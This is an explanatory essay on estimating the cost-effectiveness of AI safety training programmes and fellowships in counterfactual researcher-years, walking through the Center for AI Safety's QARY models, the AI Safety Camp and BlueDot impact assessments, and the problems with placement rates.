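# Valuing AI safety training and fellowship grants in counterfactual researcher-years

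## What these grants pay for and what is being counted

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, either because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend or because people misuse it. It includes experiments on the inner workings of trained models, tests of whether a model deceives its users, and studies of how governments should regulate the companies that build AI systems.

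Philanthropists fund a good part of AI safety research, and they also fund the training and recruitment of the people who do it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), began more than a decade ago, when the field was very small. At first it funded mainly talent pipelines and young research centres, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A talent-pipeline grant pays for a programme meant to bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it, such as a course, camp, fellowship or student group. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the Coefficient Giving team that makes such grants justifies them partly by a multiplier effect, in which someone who spends a year bringing several capable people into the field may add more research than they would have done alone. The essay also draws on the team's surveys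 and on conversations with people who now work on AI risk.

One way to judge whether a grant has this effect is to estimate how many years of research people will do because of the programme, and divide that by what the programme cost.

### The route into the field

A common first step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in London in 2022, teaches a free online course called AGI Strategy (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The course takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and participants discuss the readings in groups of about eight. BlueDot has trained over 5,000 people across all its courses, including one on biosecurity.

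The next stage is a part-time project or camp. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three months of remote work, and offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round. For a later round in 2026, Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

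Bootcamps are shorter but full-time. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day bootcamps where about 20 people live and study together on either a technical or a governance track. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want to move faster towards a fellowship, a job or their own project.

The full-time mentored fellowship is the most intensive stage before a job. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest to that point. Fellows work 40 hours a week on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, and can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded work. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for that extension in recent cohorts got it. MATS began running three fellowships a year with its autumn 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026).

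The next step is a job at a company such as Anthropic, a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Some people create their own jobs instead. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active, according to MATS (2026).

Actual careers don't always follow this sequence. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who attended one of nine late-stage fellowships, including MATS. Of these, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About as many had done the other one afterwards (11.1%) as before (12.4%), which is not what we would expect if each fellowship led straight to a job. The true overlap between programmes is probably larger, because people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. Two or three programmes can each report the same researcher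 as a success, so adding up the results of several grants can count that person more than once.

### How much money is involved

An audit of 17 talent programmes in 2026 put total spending on them at $70 million or more. That floor is too low, at least if one counts money raised as well as money spent. By funders' and programmes' own figures, Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million since 2022, a total of $85 million excluding MATS.

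Most grants are far smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grants list has an entry of $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, kept by the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, contains several more from spring 2025:

- $350,000 for the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative
- $1.69 million for the summer fellowship of PIBBSS, which recruits experienced researchers from other disciplines
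- $6.65 million for field-building by the research nonprofit FAR.AI

Adding these to the $85 million gives about $94 million. Several years of MATS cohorts probably bring the total to date well above $100 million.

An upper limit is harder to set, because funders do not report talent programmes separately. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives combined totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Talent programmes are an unknown part of these totals. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund has given more than $400 million. Fellowships and career transitions are among its main purposes, but it also supports academic research and the effective altruism movement, and its remit includes pandemics. For the whole field,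 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has estimates of 2026 giving that add up to nearly $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Talent programmes may well be a modest share of AI safety philanthropy, but the sums are large enough that it matters whether a programme adds five researchers or fifty.

### Why a placement rate is not an effect

A researcher-year, the unit for counting those researchers' work, is one year of full-time research by one person. Two people who each do research half-time for a year together supply one researcher-year.

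Programmes most often publish a placement rate, the share of their alumni who work in AI safety at a stated later date. The rate depends on the date and on which alumni are counted. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By autumn 2026, its website gave a figure of 75% for alumni who finished before 2026. The difference may mean that some people have left the field, that the latest graduates take longer to find posts, or only that MATS rounded or classified jobs differently.

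A programme's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Even a perfectly measured placement rate covers only what happened. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 70 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 65 of the 100 would have been working in AI safety anyway, the fellowship added five researchers. Its placement rate is 70%, and its uplift, the placement rate minus the rate the same people would have had without the programme, is 5 percentage points.

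An introductory course with a placement rate of 6% would have the same uplift if only 1% of its participants would have entered the field without it. Ranking the two programmes by placement rate would make the fellowship look more than ten times as good, although each added five people to the field per hundred participants.

Counterfactual rates are probably high at the later stages, because these programmes select people for qualities that would also help them get in by another route. SPAR accepts roughly one applicant in twelve. ML4Good looks for people who have already begun. MATS puts applicants through tests and interviews, and routinely admits people who have applied several times before. Someone that persistent might well have entered the field anyway. This selection doesn't show that the uplift is small, since a talented person can still fail to find a mentor, but it means that a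 placement rate of 75% is compatible with almost any effect.

Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after attending its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for them, and staff checked each case. Kairos is less sure how many would have taken such roles anyway. It believes it deserves a large fraction of the credit, based on surveys before and after its programmes, its focus on newcomers, and the fact that many of the 80 had not dealt with any other programme.

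A programme can also help the 65 people who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them in sooner. The speed-up is how much earlier each person enters because of the programme. A speed-up of three months for each of the 65 adds up to a little over 16 researcher-years, which is not obviously less than the contribution of the five people who would otherwise have stayed out.

### The general formula

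Putting these pieces together gives the value of a programme in counterfactual researcher-years, that is, years of research that nobody would otherwise have done:

value = [(participants × uplift × years per added researcher) + (people who would have entered anyway × speed-up)] × share of posts not otherwise filled × quality weight

The factors are:

- Participants: the number of people who go through the programme.
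- Uplift: the difference the programme makes to the share of them who work in the field.
- Years per added researcher: how long someone who would otherwise have stayed out goes on doing AI safety research.
- People who would have entered anyway: the participants who would have reached the field without the programme.
- Speed-up: how much earlier those people start, in years.
- Share of posts not otherwise filled: the fraction of the resulting jobs that would have stayed empty, or gone to someone clearly worse.
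- Quality weight: how much a year of these people's research is worth compared with a year of a reference researcher's.

Dividing the value by the programme's cost gives its cost-effectiveness, usually expressed as researcher-years per million dollars.

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose the five added researchers each stay for four years, for a total of 20 researcher-years. The speed-up for the other 65 adds 16.25, bringing the total to 36.25. If half the posts would otherwise have gone to equally good people, and the average alumnus's work is worth 0.8 of the reference researcher's, 14.5 quality-weighted researcher-years remain. At a cost of $1.5 million, the programme produces just under 10 of these per million dollars, or one for about $103,000.

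The answer depends heavily on how many participants would have entered anyway, which nobody has observed. If that number is 60 instead of 65, the value rises from 14.5 to 22. If all 70 would have entered anyway, the value falls to 7, all of it from speed-up. An error of five people in a hundred would be very small by the standards of this field, yet it changes the result by about half in either direction.

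The formula also applies one quality weight and one share of unfilled posts to everybody, but the people a programme adds may differ from those it merely speeds up. If the strongest participants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, the two groups need separate weights. Evaluators can also overlook the research that people do during the programme. At 10 to 12 weeks each, the 120 fellows of one MATS summer cohort do 23 to 28 researcher-years of work before any of them takes a job. An evaluator can include this work by counting each person as entering the field on the first day of the fellowship, but must then subtract any research the fellows would have done that summer anyway.

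The cost per fellow can change between cohorts. A place in the summer 2026 cohort came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, or about $3.2 million for 120 fellows, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. For summer 2027 the stipend is $19,200 and the computing budget is $24,000, a combined rise of 60% per fellow. On these items alone, the later cohort has to achieve 60% more per fellow to be equally cost-effective. Mentors also give up research time to supervise fellows, and that loss appears in no grant.

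### Why funders count research instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of field-building programmes for students and professionals. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which are researcher-years weighted for such things as ability and topic. A programme's cost-effectiveness is the expected number of QARYs with the programme, minus the number without it, divided by its cost. The purpose of the research is to make catastrophe less likely, and the Center considered measuring programmes by how much they reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). It granted that this would make very different programmes easier to compare, but it would have had to make strong assumptions about how far an extra year of research lowers the risk, and no data existed from which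 to estimate that.

Counting researcher-years gives faster feedback than trying to measure reductions in risk. Within a few years of a cohort, an evaluator can find out how many people took part, what the programme cost, where they work now and what they have published. By contrast, the absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be little evidence of whether a bootcamp in 2026 helped. Programme staff can also try to improve individual components of the estimate, for instance by recruiting people who have never heard of the field to raise the uplift, and see fairly soon whether it worked. Feedback seems to be arriving faster than it used to. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months.

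This advantage is greater for some factors than for others. Evaluators can look up head counts, costs and current jobs, but they have to infer how many participants would have entered the field anyway, from what alumni report about themselves or from what happened to similar people who never took part. Waiting longer does not reveal this number, because no one can observe what participants would have done without the programme.

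## The Center for AI Safety's model, step by step

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) models, released in July 2023, are the fullest published attempt to put numbers into a formula of this kind. CAIS also published its code and a spreadsheet that documents the inputs. The modellers wanted the results to inform funding decisions, but did not think a low score was enough reason to drop a programme from a portfolio. Their figures are now more than three years old, but anyone making such an estimate today faces the same choices.

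### What counts as one QARY

In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the modellers defined one QARY as a year of research that meets seven conditions:

- It consists of 2,000 hours of work, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.
- The person doing it is a research scientist.
- That person has average ability for the machine-learning research community.
- The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.
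- The researcher is at peak productivity.
- The work happens now, not later.
- The researcher stays in the AI profession.

Work that departs from one of these conditions counts for more or less than 1 QARY. The weights for role, ability and topic are exchange rates. The Center set a professor's role weight at 10, for example, which means it would give up 10 hours of a scientist's work for one hour of otherwise similar work by a professor. A professor of average ability who spends this year on adversarial robustness therefore produces about 10 QARYs, while a PhD student doing the same produces at most 0.1. A programme worth 50 QARYs may therefore have added more or less than 50 years of people's time.

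For each participant, the model adds up these weighted years over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × role weight × ability × topic relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Here t is the number of years since the start, and research labour is 1 for someone who does research full-time. Role weight and ability are constant over time, so they can come out of the integral, while the other five factors change over a career. The programme's benefit is the integral with the programme minus the integral without it, summed over all participants.

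This method accounts for both uplift and speed-up. If a participant would have entered the field anyway but two years later, the two curves differ for those two years, and the integral includes that difference. The model has no factor for displacement, however, so a graduate who takes a post that an equally good person would have filled counts in full.

### The simplest case

The modellers begin with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each graduates in two years, retires 60 years from now and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They work on adversarial robustness if the programme runs, and otherwise on topics that the Center considers of little relevance to safety, which get a weight of 0. The modellers also assume that every participant has average ability and stays at peak productivity, that nobody leaves AI, and that later work counts as much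 as earlier work.

With the programme, each participant's expected output is 0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs. Without it, the output is 0. Ten participants make 11.6 QARYs for $200,000, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of working years.)

The chance of becoming a scientist is 2% with or without the programme, so the average number of scientists is 0.2 either way. All the benefit comes from changing what they work on. That still counts as uplift, since they would not otherwise have worked on safety. But the result then depends on how much better the new topic is than the old one, which evaluators have to judge because they can't look it up in career records.

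### Four student programmes

The modellers then replaced these simple assumptions, a few at a time, with estimates for four programmes:

- The Atlas Fellowship, with a budget of $9 million, gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a 10-day course. It taught rationality, with some AI safety.
- MLSS, with a budget of $330,000, was the Center's own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates. The Center had already discontinued it by 2023.
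- The student group, with a budget of $350,000, is a composite of real groups at top universities.
- The undergraduate stipends, with a budget of $50,000, paid students who had found an opportunity to do safety research.

The modellers evaluated each programme as if it had not yet run, but often based their estimates on recent rounds. The table gives QARYs per $1 million after each set of changes.

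| Programme | Cost and numbers | Plus careers and roles | Plus ability and topic | Plus productivity, staying in AI and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

In the "cost and numbers" column, every participant is still worth 1.16 QARYs, and only the budget and the size of the programme change. Dividing each programme's benefit by 1.16 implies about 112 participants for Atlas, 55 for MLSS, 155 for the student group and 24 for the stipends. The cost per participant is then about $80,000 for Atlas, $6,000 for MLSS, $2,300 for the student group and $2,100 for the stipends. (For the student group, the modellers counted only students who were new that year, about a third of those they expected to take a meaningful part.)

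Next, the modellers replaced the flat 2% with a series of steps. A participant has to pursue technical safety work seriously, for example by getting a research internship, then perhaps get into a top PhD programme, and then find a position at a strong research institution. The model weights a professor at 10, a scientist at 1, and an engineer or a PhD student at 0.1, so a 5% chance of a professorship adds as much as a 50% chance of a scientist's job. Someone who finishes a PhD counts as 0.67 of a scientist on average, given the probability of each later career.

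This raises Atlas from 15 to 39. Each participant now adds the equivalent of about 0.05 of a scientist instead of 0.02. Part of that rise may come from generous inputs. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure, and they gave Atlas participants who skip a PhD much better prospects than participants in the other programmes. The stipends gain most from the same change, rising from 560 to 2,600, while the student group falls slightly.

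The next step weights the result by ability and research topic, which raises Atlas's figure almost ninefold, from 39 to 340. Most of that increase comes from topic, since the average ability weight for Atlas participants is only about 1.1. The average is about 1 for stipend holders and the student group's undergraduates, 0.9 for MLSS students and 1.5 for the student group's PhD students. The Center gave some research areas a weight of 10 or 100, so moving a small share of participants into them from areas with a weight near 0 has a large effect. MLSS gains least because the modellers thought it changed its students' later topics relatively little.

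The last set of changes accounts for lower productivity early in a career and for people who leave AI. It also discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the view that early work in a young research area matters more. At that rate, research done ten years from now counts for about 11% as much as research done today. In the invented programme, the discount alone would make a 58-year career count as about 2.9 years and cut the result from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

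Atlas's figure falls by a factor of about 70, from 340 to 4.7, because high-school students need years more study before they can do much research. The figures for MLSS and the stipends, which are for undergraduates, fall by a factor of about 50. The student group's figure falls by a factor of only about 20, because some of its members are PhD students who start research soon.

Although the figures vary between columns, the four programmes rank in the same order in each, which is also their order by cost per participant. Atlas does better than the student group per person, with about 0.38 QARYs for each participant against 0.32. It does 30 times worse per dollar because it spends about 35 times as much on each participant. If Atlas had achieved the same results at $2,300 per participant, it would have scored about 170 instead of 4.7. It might not have attracted the same students without its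 large scholarships, though the organisers were already planning to reduce them.

The model also leaves out everything except technical safety research, which is a serious omission for a programme that mainly taught rationality. A low score for Atlas means it was an expensive way to produce safety researchers, but the fellowship may still have been worth its cost for other reasons.

### How a social event came to be worth 150 QARYs

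The results for professionals are much higher. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, as well as a workshop and a social event on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. In the challenge, teams competed for a prize by working on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input.

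| Programme | Budget | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | about $300 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | about $200 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | about $15 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, the social produces 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 85 times as many as the best student programme. This result depends on several assumptions combined.

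The event was cheap and well attended. A reader who ran the code got a figure of about 310 attendees. The modellers counted anyone they thought had stayed more than five minutes.

Many of those attendees were senior. After applying the role weights, the same reader got the equivalent of 680 research scientists. Only professors have a weight above 1, so they must account for at least three fifths of that total.

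The modellers also assumed that attending would change people's research very slightly. On the scale where adversarial robustness is 1, the relevance of an attendee's topic rises on average from 0.206 to 0.257, and the gain lasts for the rest of their career.

Multiplying 680 scientists by 0.0515 and by 60 years gives 2,100 QARYs, which matches the published figure before discounting. Discounting and the other late adjustments then reduce this by a factor of 14, to 150. The reduction is smaller than for students because professionals can change what they work on immediately.

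The calculation is easy to reproduce, but the gain of 0.05 is harder to justify. It seems to come from a single line of code, which computes 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100 and divides the total, 20.6, by 400 attendees. The reader took this to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2, and was surprised that a social could have such an effect. The line could also mean that there is a 20% chance that one attendee takes up a topic with a weight of 100, and a 20% chance that one takes up a topic with a weight of 3. If so, about 97% of the event's value comes from the chance that one attendee takes up the topic with a weight of 100.

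On that reading, the assumption is more plausible than it first looks, since one conversation at a conference could conceivably change somebody's research. But no one could confirm a one-in-five chance by looking at a single event, and the result is directly proportional to that chance. If the chance were really 2%, the social would be worth around 15 QARYs, or nearly 3,000 per $1 million, which is still well above every student programme. The model also applies the same gain to everyone, so it treats a professor as being as likely to change direction as a PhD student. Professors with established research groups may well be harder to influence, and they account for most of the weight in the calculation.

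The code divides by 400 attendees, although simulated attendance averages about 312. Dividing by 312 would raise the gain per person by a little over a quarter, so if this apparent mismatch is an error, the model undervalues the social.

The 60-year horizon has little effect on the estimate, even though few people who attend a conference today will still be doing research in 2080. With a 20% discount, about two thirds of the value of a constant stream of research comes in the first five years, and only about 1% comes after year 20. An evaluator could therefore check most of the claimed effect within a few years by comparing what attendees worked on before the event with what they work on now.

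Role weights, by contrast, cut the Trojan Detection Challenge's result from 1,800 to 690, because many of its contestants were engineers, who have a weight of 0.1. The modellers assumed that the other contestants already spent half their time on trojans, which have a weight of 10, and half on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. After the contest, 2% of their research moves to trojans, and the average rises to 5.15. The lasting effect on each scientist is therefore an increase of 0.1, or about 2% of the value of their existing work.

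The modellers also tried two changes. A workshop with $75,000 less prize money would cost $35,000 and produce 250 of the original 360 QARYs, making it about twice as cost-effective. A contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but on how to keep AI systems from seeking power, would produce 490 QARYs for $50,000. Almost all of the improvement over the original contest comes from giving the new topic a weight of 100 instead of 10.

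None of these figures is an estimate of what $1 million would buy. A funder cannot hold 190 socials at the same conference, and the modellers thought socials would be harder to expand than workshops or prizes. About $2,700 of the social's $5,200 budget covers fixed costs, so a moderate rise in the cost of staff time could leave nothing to spend on attendees.

### Funding a researcher directly

The modellers compared these results with two hypothetical grants that pay for research directly. A $500,000 grant for a research scientist to work on trojans for a year produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. A $250,000 grant for a PhD student to work on trojans for five years produces 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million. By this comparison, the student group, at 140 QARYs per $1 million, is nearly as good a use of money as funding a scientist, and the undergraduate stipends, at 340, are twice as good.

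One reader asked how a single year of work could be equivalent to 80 or more, and another worked out most of the answer. Both hypothetical researchers have ten times the average ability, and trojans have ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness, so each year starts at 100 QARYs. Without the grant, both would work on topics with a weight of 0, so the model subtracts nothing for the work they would have done anyway.

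The modellers confirmed this and explained the remaining steps. Over a single year, the 20% discount reduces the average value of research to a bit less than 0.9, and the scientist is slightly below peak productivity. Together these bring 100 down to 84. For the PhD student, they gave a rough calculation: 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for role × 5 years × 0.5 for discounting = 12.5. They said more exact numbers would give 8.4, which is close to the published 8.7.

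The scientist's tenfold ability affects this comparison more than any other assumption. The modellers said it presumes that the funder can reliably identify unusually productive researchers. They made no such assumption for the student programmes, whose participants have close to average ability. If the scientist also had average ability, the grant would yield 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170. The student group would then be eight times as cost-effective as the grant, and even MLSS would be slightly more cost-effective. If a student programme could find people with ten times the average ability, its result would also rise tenfold. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well the modellers thought funders and programmes could spot talent.

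A later reader could not find the tenfold figure in the published code. Every ability setting in the parameter files seemed to be 1, as did the average ability that the code printed for all the models. The published results could still be right. Without a factor of ten, the scientist grant would come to 8.4 QARYs instead of 84, so the modellers may have included it in another setting or used a different version of the code. But if the reader is right, someone who downloads the code cannot easily change the assumption on which the baseline most depends, or the smaller differences in ability between the student programmes.

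### Where the inputs came from

Some inputs came from practitioners with direct experience of running the programmes, and others from the Center's staff. The modellers say they supplied most of the assumptions themselves, second-hand and after "a short moment of thought", then adjusted them for consistency and for disagreements between staff and practitioners. They sometimes changed the definition of an input after practitioners had answered.

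Outside practitioners estimated how many people a programme would reach for its budget, and which topics participants would work on before and after it. The Center's staff decided how much each topic was worth. Each programme's estimated effect on topic relevance therefore combines the practitioners' guesses about participants' behaviour with the Center's judgement about research priorities. The discount rate and the estimates of participants' ability also reflected the Center's views.

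The role weights were also a judgement. One commenter offered some support for treating a scientist as worth ten PhD students, on the grounds that it is hard to become a scientist at a strong institution and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. But citations are an imperfect guide to the value of safety research, and they reflect career length as well as quality.

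The modellers had no input from Atlas's key organisers, which they gave as a particular reason for caution. They also admitted that asking practitioners about changes of topic was not a robust way to estimate something so important. They suggested that a better study would compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

Readers raised the same point. One asked which inputs to each main result came from the Center's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another could not tell why practitioners believed the numbers they gave. The modellers replied that they hoped to offer a useful framework rather than confident conclusions, and that in future they would want to survey participants before and after they took part.

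The Center for AI Safety tested how far the student results depended on some of the less controversial inputs. It widened and narrowed the gap in weight between scientists and other roles by a factor of about three, raised and lowered fixed costs other than labour by the same factor, and changed the chances of getting a research job by about a third. Only the change in role weights for the student group moved any programme's result by a factor of three or more.

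These tests offer limited reassurance because they did not vary the most uncertain inputs. An error of a third would be small for a guess about how many high-school students will become professors. The modellers considered topic relevance separately and found that plausible views about it could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000.

### Later uses of the model

Within six months, Covarrubias (2023) had used the models to argue for a new project, an organisation to help AI safety groups at universities. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, where he planned the project on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), he cited the models as early evidence that building up the field was unusually cost-effective. He also called them, together with some internal models at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the most detailed so far but "still pretty simplistic".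 He suspected they missed spillovers from student groups, and wanted a model of outreach to professors and graduate students. By April 2024 CEA was looking for a second co-founder to help turn the project into an independent organisation.

Others have used QARYs without the rest of the model, which makes mistakes easy. Holton estimated that AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, spent about $30,000 for each new researcher. Assuming that each would do 10 quality-adjusted and discounted years of work, Holton calculated 333 QARYs per $1 million and thought this was similar to the Center's result for MLSS. That result is actually 19, and the figure close to 333 is the one for undergraduate stipends.

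Another reader pointed out that 10 discounted years is impossible at the Center's rate. If each year is worth 20% less than the one before, even an endless career adds up to only five. The estimate also ignored the low weight for engineers. Holton then reduced the 10 years to 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and gave the rest no value, which lowered the result to about 75. Holton added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that to under 40, about a ninth of the original estimate.

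*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a more recent calculator published by a first-year university student in 2026, uses a similar unit for a single career. It weights a new graduate's work at 0.3 for the first two years, 0.7 for the next two and 0.8 after that. It counts work only until AGI arrives, which by default leaves 3.6 working years, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years. It also includes the displacement factor that the Center's integral lacks. By default, it counts only the 30% of the work that nobody else would have done, which leaves about half a quality-adjusted year.

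The student also converted research into lower risk, a step the Center had avoided. The student assumed that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, but was less confident in this number than in any other and knew of no one who had measured it. After a forecaster found two errors in the sources for other inputs, the student warned that more of the numbers were probably wrong and advised people to enter their own in the calculator.

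## Counting added researchers from career records and alumni surveys

The Center for AI Safety's modellers relied mostly on informed guesses about how far a programme would change people's careers. Other evaluators compare alumni's current work with their earlier plans, or ask alumni how much difference the programme made. The choice of method can change the estimate more than tenfold, as it did for AI Safety Camp.

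### Eight careers out of 101

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts people interested in the field into project teams with a mentor. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) estimates how many participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The camp's organisers paid Arb, a research firm, $10,000 for the work. Two of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the organisers could comment on the report before it came out.

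Holton used a survey of participants from every camp, which 24 of 249 people answered, and a search for the career histories of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. The search did not depend on people replying. Those three camps were long enough ago for later careers to be visible, and their format was similar because they all ran online.

Of the 101 people, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. Twenty-one (20.8%) first published on these subjects after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that grew out of it. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. Holton thought Fabien Roger, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was representative of the eight.

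Four of the 24 survey respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton also calculated a rate assuming the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who did not reply. That rate is 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

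Holton preferred the 7.9% figure and was 70% confident that the true rate was 5–10%. Holton had expected a lower rate, thinking that virtually everyone would already have been on their way into the field.

The 7.9% could be wrong in either direction. The eight would not include a machine-learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp, since Holton excluded people with earlier research experience, or an engineer or policy specialist who never publishes. But they could include someone who published once and then left the field. The camp also attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who first published soon after it might have done so anyway. Even if Holton classified everyone correctly, a standard 95% interval for 8 out of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%.

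The survey rate is even less reliable. One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was Leech, the Arb director, and without him the rate would be 3 of 23, or 13%. The assessment also gives the number of these respondents as four (17%) in one place and five (21%) in another.

### From a conversion rate to a cost

The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants a year. At a conversion rate of 5–10%, that would produce five to ten new researchers a year. The cost per new researcher therefore ranges from $6,000 (ten for $60,000) to $60,000 (five for $300,000). The assessment's summary gives a narrower range, from $12,000 (five for $60,000) to $30,000 (ten for $300,000).

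That range does not describe any single camp, because its lower end combines the small budget with the low conversion rate and its upper end combines the large budget with the high one. A funder knows the budget before making the grant. For a $60,000 budget, the estimate is $6,000 to $12,000 per new researcher, and for a $300,000 budget, it is $30,000 to $60,000. These estimates assume that both budgets would pay for 100 places and that the cheaper camp would convert as many people. The organisers would presumably dispute this, since they asked for more money.

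Applying the same arithmetic to each of the measured rates gives a much wider spread:

| Basis for the rate | Rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Respondent called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Plausible change of direction (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
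| Pivotal, with non-respondents as zero (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |

For comparison, Holton and Yagudin looked at skill-building grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants to individuals. These grants cost an average of $53,000 per year of training. If every grant created a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, an assumption that strongly favors the grants, the camp would still be cheaper at any conversion rate above 5.7%, even with the large budget. At 1.6% with that budget, the camp would cost more than three times as much.

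The calculation also applies a rate from three earlier camps to larger ones. The fourth camp had 32 participants, not counting research leads, and the ninth had 130. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton agreed that this was a concern and said it was why the tracking data covered only the three online camps. The 7.9% therefore comes from more similar camps, but it is a less certain guide to any other camp. Leech, for instance, thought the encouragement he got from the camp would work far better in person.

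The full cost of a working researcher is higher than $12,000 or $30,000. One participant left a job, spent four months on a camp project and studying, then did two rounds of MATS and about a year of grant-funded independent research, and someone had to pay for each of those steps.

### What people planned before they started

Holton had to infer from old publications whether someone had been heading for a career in AI safety. BlueDot Impact had better information about its 2022 AI alignment course because it had asked applicants about their experience and career plans. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 participants to early 2024. Eighteen worked on AI safety when the course began. Two years later, 123 (about 36%), including the original 18, did so roughly full-time.

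A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase of 105 people, or 31% of the cohort, to the course. BlueDot instead used the plans participants gave in 2022 and their answers to a 2024 survey to estimate that 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course. That is 5.8% of participants, within Holton's range for the camp. The course cost BlueDot about £440 per student, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. If BlueDot had claimed all 105, the cost would have been about £1,400 each.

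Plans stated before the course are better evidence than plans remembered afterwards, because people can't revise an earlier statement after getting a job offer. But stated plans don't show what people would have done without the course. BlueDot's estimate leaves out people who already intended to work on AI safety in 2022, though some of them might have given up without the course. It may also include people who had no such intention but would have entered the field by another route, especially as public interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is hard to know which error is larger.

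In these two cases, the evaluators credited the programme with only about one in six of the people whom a placement rate might count as successes (8 of the 48 camp participants with publications, and 20 of the 123 BlueDot alumni). This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both evaluations treated earlier interest or experience as a sign that someone would have entered the field anyway, and a flaw in that rule would affect both. The ratio also may not hold for later-stage fellowships, where nearly everyone has earlier interest and the rule would credit the programme with almost nobody.

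### Alumni who do not answer

A survey can also mislead on the simpler question of what alumni do now. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong), and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so MATS reported that 78% were doing alignment work.

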